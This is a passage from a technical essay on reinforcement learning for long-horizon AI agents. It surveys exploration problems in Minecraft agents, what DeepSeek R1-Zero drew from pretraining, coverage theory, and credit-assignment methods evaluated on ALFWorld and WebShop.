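With the same practice and rewards, a policy that started from random weights made almost no progress. It never learned to collect logs reliably, and logs are normally the first item. A single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so a policy that attacks half the time at random has a (1/2)⁶⁰ chance of getting one, or about one in a billion billion. This is a very clear example of the 1/qⁿ problem, and rewards for later items can't help an agent that never gets the first.

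The imitating policy got as far as making furnaces but couldn't learn to smelt iron, probably because it almost never smelted any by chance. It got past this point after extra training to imitate videos about the early game. After reinforcement learning, the agent collected diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal did so in 15% and 12% of episodes.

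*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent, DreamerV3, that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. It gathers experience in the game and also practises on short sequences that the model predicts. The agent earned one point for each of twelve items, from the first log to the diamond. All ten trained agents found at least one diamond.

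| | VPT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | about 70,000 hours of video, plus 1,962 hours with recorded actions | none |
| Rewards | for each item up to a diamond pickaxe | for each of 12 items up to a diamond |
| Controls | a player's mouse and keyboard | easier block breaking and simplified crafting |
| Practice in the game | 14 billion frames | 100 million steps |
| Computing | 720 graphics processors for 9 days, for the imitation stage | 1 graphics processor for 9 days |
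| Episodes with a diamond after training | almost 20% | 0.4% |

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without demonstrations and with far less compute than VPT, but its task was easier. Blocks broke more easily, so the agent didn't need the long run of identical key presses that VPT's untrained policy failed to produce. Crafting was also simplified, so the agent didn't have to drag items around a menu. These changes make n in the formula much smaller. Nobody has shown that DreamerV3 would have found a diamond with a player's controls.

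The staged rewards matter at least as much. Suppose an agent that has one item finds the next in a tenth of its attempts. If only the diamond earned a reward, the first success would take about 10¹² attempts. With a reward for every item, each stage takes about ten. People chose the twelve items because they knew how to get a diamond, so the list gives the agent much of what a demonstration would. The list is also far shorter than a recording, which suggests that experts might help with less effort by writing down a project's milestones than by having their work recorded for six weeks. But milestones weren't enough by themselves, since three other algorithms trained with the same rewards and controls never found a diamond.

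DreamerV3's 0.4% also shows that an agent can succeed without being reliable. Its lead developer, Danijar Hafner, said the agent needs about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond (Scientific American, 2025).

Baker and colleagues found that about 100 hours of recordings with actions, costing roughly $2,000, would have been enough to label the free videos about as well as the larger set VPT used. A small set of complete recordings of long projects might likewise help developers fill gaps in a much larger set of incomplete ones. But nobody has posted 70,000 hours of video of people managing six-week projects from start to finish.

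In a later design, human recordings replaced practice in the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of the paid players' recordings from the VPT project. The agent learned to simulate Minecraft from these recordings, practised only inside its own simulation, and then found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes in the real game, using a mouse and keyboard. Using recordings this way is most relevant to work where failed attempts are slow or dangerous. But the recordings have to show what happens when things go wrong, or the simulation will leave those failures out.

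### A model's own successes

Language agents start with a much better policy than a random Minecraft player, but groups in which every rollout fails are still a practical problem. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the backward method to language agents. They trained two small language models on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as chilling an apple and putting it on a counter, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

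The agent starts near the end of a successful trajectory. When it succeeds often enough from there (60% of the time in ALFWorld), training moves the start back by three actions. Once the agent can do most tasks from the beginning, a second stage trains it on situations it reaches through its own choices, which the successful trajectories may not include. In both stages, the method scores early actions by how often the agent succeeds from the point they lead to.

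The gains are large. These are success rates for the smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) and the larger one (7 billion). GRPO is a standard method that compares complete rollouts, much as in the February bug example.

| Method | ALFWorld, smaller / larger model | WebShop, smaller / larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No training, prompting only | 4.1% / 14.8% | 5.2% / 7.8% |
| GRPO | 72.8% / 77.6% | 56.8% / 66.1% |
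| Du and colleagues | 90.1% / 96.1% | 80.2% / 82.6% |

In a separate test on WebShop, the smaller model reached 68.8% with the backward stage alone and 74.7% with the second stage added. Scoring early actions accounted for the rest of the gain. The comparison with GRPO isn't quite fair, because GRPO had no successful trajectories to start from, and Du and colleagues took its scores from earlier work.

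The method assumes one successful trajectory for every training task, but the paper doesn't say whether a person, another model or the agent itself produced it. The source hardly matters for these tasks, because even the smaller model could have found many of the trajectories itself. Before training, it succeeded at 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks, or about once in 24 attempts.

*CRPS* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) saves the agent's chance successes and restarts later rollouts from points inside them. This consistently beat GRPO training on complete episodes on the same two benchmarks. A model's own success can therefore replace a person's, at least when the model succeeds occasionally.

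An average success rate can include tasks on which the model always fails. Before training, the smaller model scored 0.0% on ALFWorld tasks that involve finding and placing two objects, but GRPO raised this to 53.5% with no trajectories to start from. Presumably the model learned to handle one object first and then sometimes managed two. Training on easier tasks can evidently lead to the first success on a harder one, though going from one object to two is a much smaller step than going from a one-week project to a six-week project.

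A stronger model can also supply the first success. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training an agent called ROME, describes restarting the agent from points in successful trajectories, which come either from its own attempts or from a teacher model. On a difficult task where all ordinary rollouts failed, restarting near the end of such a trajectory produced successes to learn from. *Save, Load and Learn* (Li, Wang and He, 2026) explains the method in more detail and requires only that the trajectory has been verified as a success. For very long tasks, *KLong* (2026) first trains an agent to imitate trajectories and then applies reinforcement learning with gradually longer time limits. A teacher model doesn't help, though, with projects that no model can yet do.

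The exploration argument for human recordings is strongest when no available model ever succeeds at a project, even with easier versions of the task, a later starting point or a list of milestones. Only some projects that take weeks meet this condition, and fewer do as models improve. Recording them would also take a lot of work. Salimans and Chen needed only one recording because their agent played the same game every time, but Du and colleagues used one trajectory for each training task. At one recording per task, a thousand six-week projects would take about 115 person-years.

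## What reasoning models took from human text

R1-Zero is the main evidence for the premise that language models have learned to reason without human-written examples of reasoning. DeepSeek didn't record any mathematicians at work to train it, but it started from a model trained on a large part of the internet, so in one sense it did get human-written examples of reasoning.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

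*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training, which began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens but had no further training. At each training step, the model received 32 questions whose answers a program could check, such as maths problems and programming exercises, and wrote 16 answers to each. It was instructed to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers.

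A program then scored every answer. The model earned one reward for a correct result and another for using the markers properly. The program compared maths results with a reference answer and ran tests on code. The model saw no worked solutions, and the reward did not depend on what the reasoning contained.

As in the February bug example, training compares each answer's reward with the group's average, but it also divides by the standard deviation, so rare successes count for more:

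A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here r is the answer's reward and A is its weight. If 8 of the 16 answers are correct and all use the right format, each correct one gets a weight of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.9 and the others about −0.26.

Over 10,400 training steps, in which the model generated about 5.3 million answers, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%.

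The responses also grew steadily during training, until the model was writing hundreds to thousands of tokens before answering. DeepSeek raised the response limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 after 8,200 steps, and both length and accuracy jumped. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often.

DeepSeek had deliberately left out demonstrations. Its researchers suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, partly because people often omit the reflection and checking that led to them. This omission is a small-scale example of Newman's gap between process and product. R1-Zero learned to write something more like the scratch paper behind a textbook solution than the tidy solution itself. This is evidence for the rollout side, at least on problems that take a person minutes or hours.

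### What the cold-start examples changed

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make DeepSeek-R1, a model for the public, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand "cold-start" examples of long reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero had already managed without the cold-start examples, although their name suggests that reinforcement learning needed them to get going. Most of the examples also came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several of its solutions to each problem and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, another model used these as a pattern for rewriting the rest, and people checked the results.

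| Test | R1-Zero | After cold-start examples | After reinforcement learning on reasoning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The model trained on the cold-start examples was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and somewhat better at programming, but much worse at competition maths. DeepSeek attributes the drop in maths performance to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then reversed most of the drop, though the final R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad. The examples mainly taught the model how to present its reasoning, so R1's cold start is poor evidence that a model needs people to show it how to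 reason.

### What pretraining had already supplied

A better objection is that R1-Zero started from a base model already trained on human text. That model solved 15.6% of AIME problems before any reinforcement learning. At that rate, a group of 16 answers to a training question would contain at least one correct answer 93% of the time, so R1-Zero rarely needed many groups to get its first success on questions of that difficulty.

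DeepSeek largely accepts that its reasoning models drew on human text. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model had seen many examples of reasoning and could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from other AI systems. A model's tendency to stop and correct itself may also come from pretraining. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) cites earlier work that found this behavior in base models before any reinforcement learning.

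AlphaZero started with random moves, but R1-Zero started with a model already trained on human text, so the "Zero" means something different in each name. R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason well with no demonstrations other than those in ordinary text. Extending this result to long projects would require showing that ordinary text prepares a model for them equally well.

### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

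If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at choosing among things it can already do, it won't add abilities that pretraining left out. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning is limited in this way by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@256 roughly indicates what it can do at all.

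The researchers compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on 821 maths problems that it had not trained on:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
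|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In another comparison, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME when it had many attempts. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain such results. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard school-level problems and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

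A model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed, so imitation had added something that reinforcement learning had not. This is evidence for using demonstrations, but these came from a machine that had gained much of its own skill through reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning is still useful if it only makes agents more reliable. An agent that succeeds on its first attempt is far more useful than one that needs 50, especially if each attempt takes days. But the study suggests that reinforcement learning won't help an agent finish a six-week project if its base model never finishes one in as many attempts as the developer can afford. The study didn't cover training on the scale of R1-Zero's, though. Its models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the run in the table lasted 450 steps.

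*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found much the same with short training. It examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, but the base model solved all of them when allowed up to 64 attempts. Most of the benefit of short training came from better formatting. Longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

Several groups argue that reinforcement learning can do more than this. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models learned new skills by combining old ones, in tasks where the output of one text-changing function becomes the input of the next. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also cite ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues. ProRL argues that a model trained for long enough can solve problems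 that its base model fails even with extensive sampling.

Some of these gains may not appear in total scores. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the overall pass@256 didn't reflect the improvement. A fall like the one in Yue and colleagues' table can therefore occur even when a model gains new abilities.

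### Experiments with known training data

It is hard to tell whether an ability is new when nobody knows everything a model read in pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on an artificial language. One rule might let the model replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single replacements, performed one after another.

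Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right letter. The output limit was too short for the model to reduce the harder strings one replacement at a time. On the two hardest of five levels, the starting model solved none of the 32 test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

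It did so by finding shortcuts. Two replacements turn "bae" into "bc" and then "a", and the model learned to go from "bae" to "a" in a single step, which pretraining had never included. These shortcuts became more common than ordinary replacements after roughly 12,500 rounds of training, so a short experiment would not have shown the change.

The researchers also tried training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it copied the invalid steps in those attempts too. Reinforcement learning also used the failed attempts, discouraging steps that were more common in failures than in successes. The main result held when the researchers trained an existing 4-billion-parameter language model to simplify logic circuits.

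Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained small models from scratch on word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct.

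On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. But pass@128 rose when the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could occasionally solve at the start. It rose both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting models had almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were far beyond anything in pretraining.

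This largely settles the dispute for short reasoning. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models on school and competition problems, which pretraining covers well, so there was little new ability to gain. Reinforcement learning can add ability when a model already has the component skills and the practice problems are just beyond what it can reliably do. For long projects, that depends on whether the base model has those skills and whether a developer can find suitable problems that take between one day and six weeks of work.

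### Coverage

Researchers use the word "coverage" for how much probability a base model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define it precisely. Let π₀ be the base model, and let π* be the best policy once training includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The coverage coefficient is the largest value, over all prompts x and responses y, of this ratio:

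C = π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

Suppose the best policy always answers a question with a certain proof, and the base model writes that proof once in 1,000 attempts. The ratio is then 1,000. C is roughly the number of responses someone would have to draw from the base model to get a good one by chance, so a low C means good coverage.

Foster and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid this cost in general. They consider simplified models with d adjustable parameters and rewards that differ by at most 1. In the worst case, a learner must either obtain scores for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples that is at least of the order of

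min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C }

With a weak penalty and enough parameters, the first two terms are very large, so C sets the limit. The proof uses a case in which one good response is hidden among many poor ones. The learner can search through settings of the model until one favours the hidden response, which takes time exponential in d, or sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C draws.

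The number of scores a learner needs doesn't have to grow with C. The paper gives an algorithm that draws many responses but needs scores for only the most informative ones. This would help if grading were the main expense, as when experts have to read research papers. But someone still has to pay for each attempt at a six-week project, which is expensive.

A base model can often produce a complete solution to a problem that needs only short reasoning, because the web contains a huge number of complete worked solutions, many of which fit on a page. Its training data contains very few complete records of projects that took weeks, but it does include fragments of them, such as project plans, bug reports, code reviews and accounts of what went wrong.

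A base model can cover every fragment of a project well but the whole project poorly. Suppose a project depends on 40 major decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly with probability one half, regardless of what happened before. If the best policy always chooses correctly, the ratio of its probability of success to the base model's is 2 for each decision and 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, for the whole project. The same compounding made first successes so rare in the combination lock.

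Foster and colleagues also prove that a learner can sometimes avoid the larger number. Their second algorithm returns to points partway through a response, explores from there and learns the last steps first, somewhat like Salimans and Chen's backward method. The computation it needs depends on the ratio for single steps, which would be 2 in this example. A step can be a larger unit, such as a lemma in a proof.

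This result requires that the learner can return to earlier points and that the best policy has a particular mathematical form, which lets the learner estimate the value of unfinished responses. The paper presents the result as a proof of concept, and the work required still grows with the number of steps, though no longer exponentially. Developers can usually return to earlier points in a software project, but nobody has shown that real projects have the required form.

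### From fragments to a whole project

Agents may not need to have seen a whole project, because they work through one step by step, choosing a sensible next action from the current state of the work. Human text describes many such states and what people did in them. It also describes projects at different scales, in short texts such as a two-page plan for a six-week project, an account of one week's work, or a discussion of one bug. An agent could use the plan to choose the week's work and the week's work to choose the day's, and each choice would resemble something it had read.

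The controlled experiments give this argument some support. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model built its shortcuts from single steps, and Zhang and colleagues' models went from problems with up to 10 operations to problems with up to 20.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much pretraining data about a new context a model needs before reinforcement learning can carry a skill over to it. In pretraining, their models saw problems of up to 20 operations in one context but only two-operation problems in another. When the problems in the second context made up 0.1% of the data or less, later reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over. When they made up 1%, the models learned to solve 20-operation problems in that context too. Similarly, an agent that had learned to manage long software projects might need to see only short pieces of laboratory work before it could learn to manage a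 long laboratory project. But these models had seen long problems in the first context, so the experiment doesn't show that short examples are enough for a model that has never seen long ones.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used written examples to teach a small language model arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems with three to five linked parts, where the answer to each part was needed for the next. Reinforcement learning improved the model a great deal if the examples had included some two-part problems. If the examples had included only one-part problems, it brought no improvement, even though the model had the skills for each part.

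Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that their reinforcement learning started with three-part problems, so the model never practised on two-part ones, where it might have had an occasional success to learn from.

Their main experiment supports the same conclusion. It used two kinds of problem, one best solved by working forwards and the other by working backwards from the result. Models whose examples showed only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%, because they never discovered the other during reinforcement learning. A model whose examples showed both reached at least 95% by learning when to use each.

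*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model can know the individual steps of a task and still fail to combine them. The experiments compared reinforcement learning on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, with reinforcement learning on sequences of such operations. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed different operations, while training on sequences helped with both. The gap was widest in tasks where the model had to complete several branches of work and then merge them. Every model was close to perfect on the single operations in these tasks, but the model trained only on single operations quickly fell to almost zero on whole tasks as they got longer.

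Many long projects branch into parts that are built separately and must later fit together. A software team may build the database and the interface separately and find out in week five whether they work together. A model may have read thousands of accounts of building each one and still be bad at keeping the two consistent.

These are serious reasons to doubt that learning from fragments prepares an agent for a whole project, but they don't show that agents need recordings of whole projects. The models trained by He and colleagues learned to handle sequences from their own attempts, without any demonstrations. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model did need examples, but two-part examples were enough to get it started on problems with up to five parts. An agent might similarly be trained on two-day tasks in which the second day's work depends on the first. Such tasks would be far cheaper to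 design or record than six-week projects.

But all these experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and in most of them a long problem is just a short one with more of the same steps. A long project can require decisions that hardly ever come up in a short one, such as throwing away a month's work because an early assumption was wrong. Written accounts often mention such decisions but rarely include what the team knew at the time. If a base model almost never makes such a decision at the right time, it won't learn to by practicing how to join the fragments it already has. Recordings could help, but a developer might need only the days around each decision and enough of the earlier work to explain it.

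## Credit assignment over thousands of steps

Once some attempts at a project succeed, training still has to distinguish their good steps from their bad ones. The fifth premise of the case for rollouts is that training can do this, even though a six-week software project might get only one score for ten thousand actions.

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks for agents. They found that a single final score becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers usually respond by creating scores for individual steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, counts 31 methods designed wholly or partly for agents.

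### The policy gradient and its noise

Reinforcement learning usually changes a language model's weights in the direction of the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and J(θ) for the average score of its rollouts. At step t, the agent takes action aₜ in situation sₜ. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction of change in the weights that makes this action more probable. The advantage Aₜ is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that situation. Σ adds up the steps of a rollout, and E averages over rollouts. Training should therefore make each action more probable in proportion to how much better than usual it was.

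Nobody knows the true advantages, so credit assignment means estimating them. GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero, gives every action in a rollout the same estimate. In the February bug example, where two of eight rollouts succeed, the standard deviation of the scores is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Dividing the weights of +0.75 and −0.25 by this gives +1.73 for every action in a successful rollout and −0.58 for every action in a failed one.

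Now suppose the eight rollouts are long projects, and one of the successful agents chose a poor database design and spent two thousand actions working around it. The poor choice and all the workarounds get +1.73. One of the failed agents chose a good design but broke the program on the last day, so its good choice gets −0.58.

These errors average out, but slowly. Suppose half of all rollouts use a poor design and succeed 20% of the time, while the other half use a good design and succeed 30% of the time. The average push is then about −0.12 for the poor design and +0.12 for the good one, so training moves in the right direction overall. But each rollout pushes by +1.73 if it succeeds or −0.58 if it fails, which is much more than the difference between the averages.

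With N rollouts split evenly between the designs, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 2 × 0.433 / √N. A true difference Δ is twice this standard error when N is about 3/Δ². A decision that changes the chance of success by ten percentage points therefore takes about 300 rollouts to detect, and one that changes it by a single point takes about 30,000. Longer projects contain more decisions, most of which are likely to matter less individually.

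The other steps also add noise. The same weights produce all of the agent's actions, so steps that made no difference to the outcome still push the weights in random directions, and the total of T random pushes grows roughly with √T. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 therefore makes this noise ten times larger, and averaging it back down takes 100 times as many rollouts. In the talk *Scaling to Long Horizons*, Taylor and Taylor (2026), two founders of the company General Reasoning, list this growing variability as one of the main problems in training on long trajectories.

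Shared weights also help, though. An agent may have hundreds of chances in one project to run the tests after an edit, so evidence about that habit builds up quickly, while it chooses the database design only once. Giving every step the same credit probably works reasonably well for teaching habits but poorly for teaching decisions that come up once per project.

### Tests of better estimates

Researchers have tested several ways to estimate advantages more precisely, mostly on ALFWorld and WebShop, the household tasks and simulated shop that Du and colleagues used. The success rates below come from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each cell gives the result for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then one with 7 billion.

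| How training assigns credit | ALFWorld, Tan | ALFWorld, Wen | WebShop, Tan | WebShop, Wen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally to every step (GRPO) | 72.8 / 77.6 | 78.1 / 87.5 | 56.8 / 66.1 | 58.3 / 65.9 |
| With a value function (PPO) | 54.4 / 80.4 | 64.8 / 79.7 | 51.5 / 68.7 | 57.0 / 67.4 |
| By comparing actions in the same state (GiGPO) | 86.7 / 90.8 | 86.7 / 88.3 | 65.0 / 72.8 | 67.2 / 68.8 |
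| With hindsight (HCAPO) | 87.0 / 91.4 | – | 68.5 / 73.8 | – |
| By deleting steps (TrajEvolve) | – | 92.2 / 95.3 | – | 71.9 / 82.0 |

The GRPO baseline's success rate with the larger model on ALFWorld is ten points higher in Wen and colleagues' results than in the earlier results that Tan and colleagues quote. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore little evidence that one is better.

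### Value functions

If only the final result earns a reward, an action's advantage is the value function's estimate after the action minus its estimate before. If the estimated chance of success falls from 30% to 20% when the agent picks a database design, that choice immediately gets an advantage of −0.10, whatever happens in the next five weeks.

Training can also use the value function's estimate at the end of week one in place of the final score. Taylor and Taylor recommend this method, called bootstrapping, for rollouts that take too long to wait for. Training then depends on an estimate that may be wrong. If the value function overrates tidy code, for example, the agent will learn to write tidy code whether or not the projects succeed.

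In the table, the method with a value function did worse than equal credit on both benchmarks with the smaller model and had mixed results with the larger one. This isn't very surprising, because the value function has to learn from the same scarce final scores as the policy. Tan and colleagues add that its estimates tend to be biased when tasks are long and rewards are rare. OpenAI Five used a value function successfully, but it had roughly half a billion games to learn from.

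A value function can start from a model that already has relevant abilities. Ross Taylor's team at Meta trained a Llama model on problems with checkable answers and started the value function from a model that was already good at judging final answers. They reported strong results in mathematics but never published the experiments. A language model's training data also includes many accounts of failed projects, so it may have some ability to recognize a project in trouble.

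### Comparing actions in the same state

GiGPO finds steps where several rollouts reach the same situation. Suppose five of eight WebShop rollouts arrive at the same page of search results. In two of them, the agent clicks on the first jacket and succeeds, while in the other three it clicks on the second and fails. GiGPO compares these five clicks, using the same subtraction and division as GRPO, and adds the result to the credit for the whole rollout. It also discounts later rewards, so a click that leads to success in fewer steps gets more credit.

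This raised the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld by 8.6 points in Wen and colleagues' comparison and by 13.9 points in the figures Tan and colleagues quote. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives evidence that precise credit helps. Its method mixes credit for the whole rollout with same-state credit, and gives the latter more weight when the model had assigned its response a low probability. The smaller model reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, but only 88.5% when the researchers shuffled the mixing weights among the steps of each rollout.

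In the same experiments, however, credit for the whole rollout alone reached 85.9%, above the 72.8% that other papers quote for GRPO. Training ran for up to 300 updates, and the score comes from the best version of the model, so some of the newer methods' advantage may come from longer and more careful training.

The comparison removes the effect of luck before the shared state but not after it. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out in *RELACE* that the estimates still depend on everything the agent does later, which in a long project may be five weeks of work. Two agents are also unlikely to reach the same half-finished program by chance. Developers can create a shared state by continuing a saved project several times, but by the arithmetic above, detecting a ten-point effect would take about 300 continuations if a quarter of them succeed.

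### Scoring steps in hindsight

HCAPO, which Tan and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the language model itself to evaluate its earlier actions. After a rollout succeeds, the method adds the successful result to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. An action that looks likely given that result probably helped produce it.

Suppose the three actions in a short rollout get hindsight scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.8, so the method multiplies the reward for each action by about 1.13, 0.75 and 1.13, and uses these figures to adjust the equal credit GRPO gives each action. In successful rollouts it keeps only the upward adjustments, so a useful step gets more than the usual +1.73, while a wasted step still gets +1.73.

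On ALFWorld, this raised the larger model's success rate from 77.6% to 91.4%. WebShop rollouts also became shorter, averaging about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8. The extra scoring took only 8.3% of training time because the model didn't have to generate anything new.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi object that HCAPO doesn't account for the probability the model assigned to an action before it was given the result. An obvious action can therefore get a high score just for being obvious. Their method compares the action's probability before and after the model is given the result. It reached 96.4% on ALFWorld with the smaller model, but they caution that even this method's action scores measure relevance, not whether the action caused the success. The scores also can't separate good steps from bad ones within a failed rollout, since a reward of zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. This is a serious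 limitation for projects on which nearly all rollouts fail.

Another approach has the agent identify which steps mattered. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an agent answering research questions periodically summarizes its work and cites the steps that produced important evidence. Training then compares these citations with those from other rollouts. A cited search gets extra credit if similar searches are cited in at least two successful rollouts, but not if they are also cited in failed ones. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of questions that take many searches to answer, the method beat the best alternative by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions.

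Yin and colleagues assume that each step contributes independently to the outcome. This assumption may be close enough for searches, but it's a poor description of a software project, where a good test suite is worth little if the team is about to drop the design it tests.

### Judging individual steps

A more direct solution is to have people judge each step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an experiment by Lightman and colleagues in which people marked every step of a model's mathematical solutions as correct or incorrect. The researchers trained a second model to predict these marks and used it to assess solutions. This improved performance by about 8% compared with training on final answers alone. Rewards for individual steps, called process rewards, are expensive even for mathematics, where a reader can usually check a step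 by itself, and nobody can check a database design that way in the first week of a project.

TrajEvolve, from October 2026, identifies redundant steps by experiment instead of relying on a human judge. It deletes one step from a successful trajectory, along with any later steps that have become impossible, and replays the rest. If the task still succeeds, it labels the deleted steps redundant. For example, if an agent walks to the bathroom and back before taking clothes from a cabinet, the method can cut the detour. It uses these labels to train a small model to recognize redundant steps, then gives the agent a bonus for necessary steps and a penalty for redundant ones. It also adds shortened versions of old trajectories to the training data.

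TrajEvolve has the highest scores in the table, but not all of the gain comes from better credit assignment. Removing the shortened and corrected trajectories hurt performance more than removing the step-by-step credit. The method also relied on a separate 14-billion-parameter model, which supplied about 2,000 successful trajectories to train the judge before reinforcement learning began.

Deleting a step to test whether it was necessary works only if developers can replay the task, and the test fails for steps that gather information. If an agent reads a file and then makes the right edit, replaying the edit without the reading still succeeds, because the edit already reflects what the agent learned from the file. Wen and colleagues therefore label all information-gathering steps as necessary. ALFWorld and WebShop contain few of these steps, but they may make up most of the work in research.

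Wen and colleagues also analyze a simplified model of training in which wasted steps become exponentially harder to eliminate as tasks get longer. They argue that training requires some rollouts with no wasted steps, and that these become exponentially rare. This is probably too pessimistic. Under the paper's own scoring rule, a success with two wasted steps scores higher than an equally long one with ten, so an agent could improve gradually without ever producing a perfect rollout.

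### Ten steps and ten thousand

In the experiments on ALFWorld and WebShop, "long-horizon" usually means about ten steps. The standard setup caps rollouts at 50 steps on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop. Wen and colleagues report that successful rollouts averaged between 8 and 11 steps on ALFWorld and between 5 and 13 on WebShop, depending on the training method.

Six weeks of work at 40 hours a week is 240 hours. An agent that took one action per minute for that long would take 14,400 actions, about a thousand times as many as in these benchmarks. The experiments show that finer credit helps even in ten-step tasks, which suggests that it would matter more in a long project, but they don't show that any of these methods would still work at that length.

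### What theory says about length

Theorists have asked whether long tasks require more attempts than short ones. Jiang and Agarwal (2018) noted in *Open Problem* that people regard long tasks as very hard, but the best bounds on the number of attempts hardly depended on length. They suspected that technical assumptions were hiding the difficulty and conjectured that the number of attempts must grow at least polynomially with the number of steps.

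A proof published in 2020 refuted the conjecture for tasks with a fixed list of states and actions and with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In these tasks, the number of attempts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles the logarithm. This is partly because a longer attempt gives the learner more chances to see what each action does.

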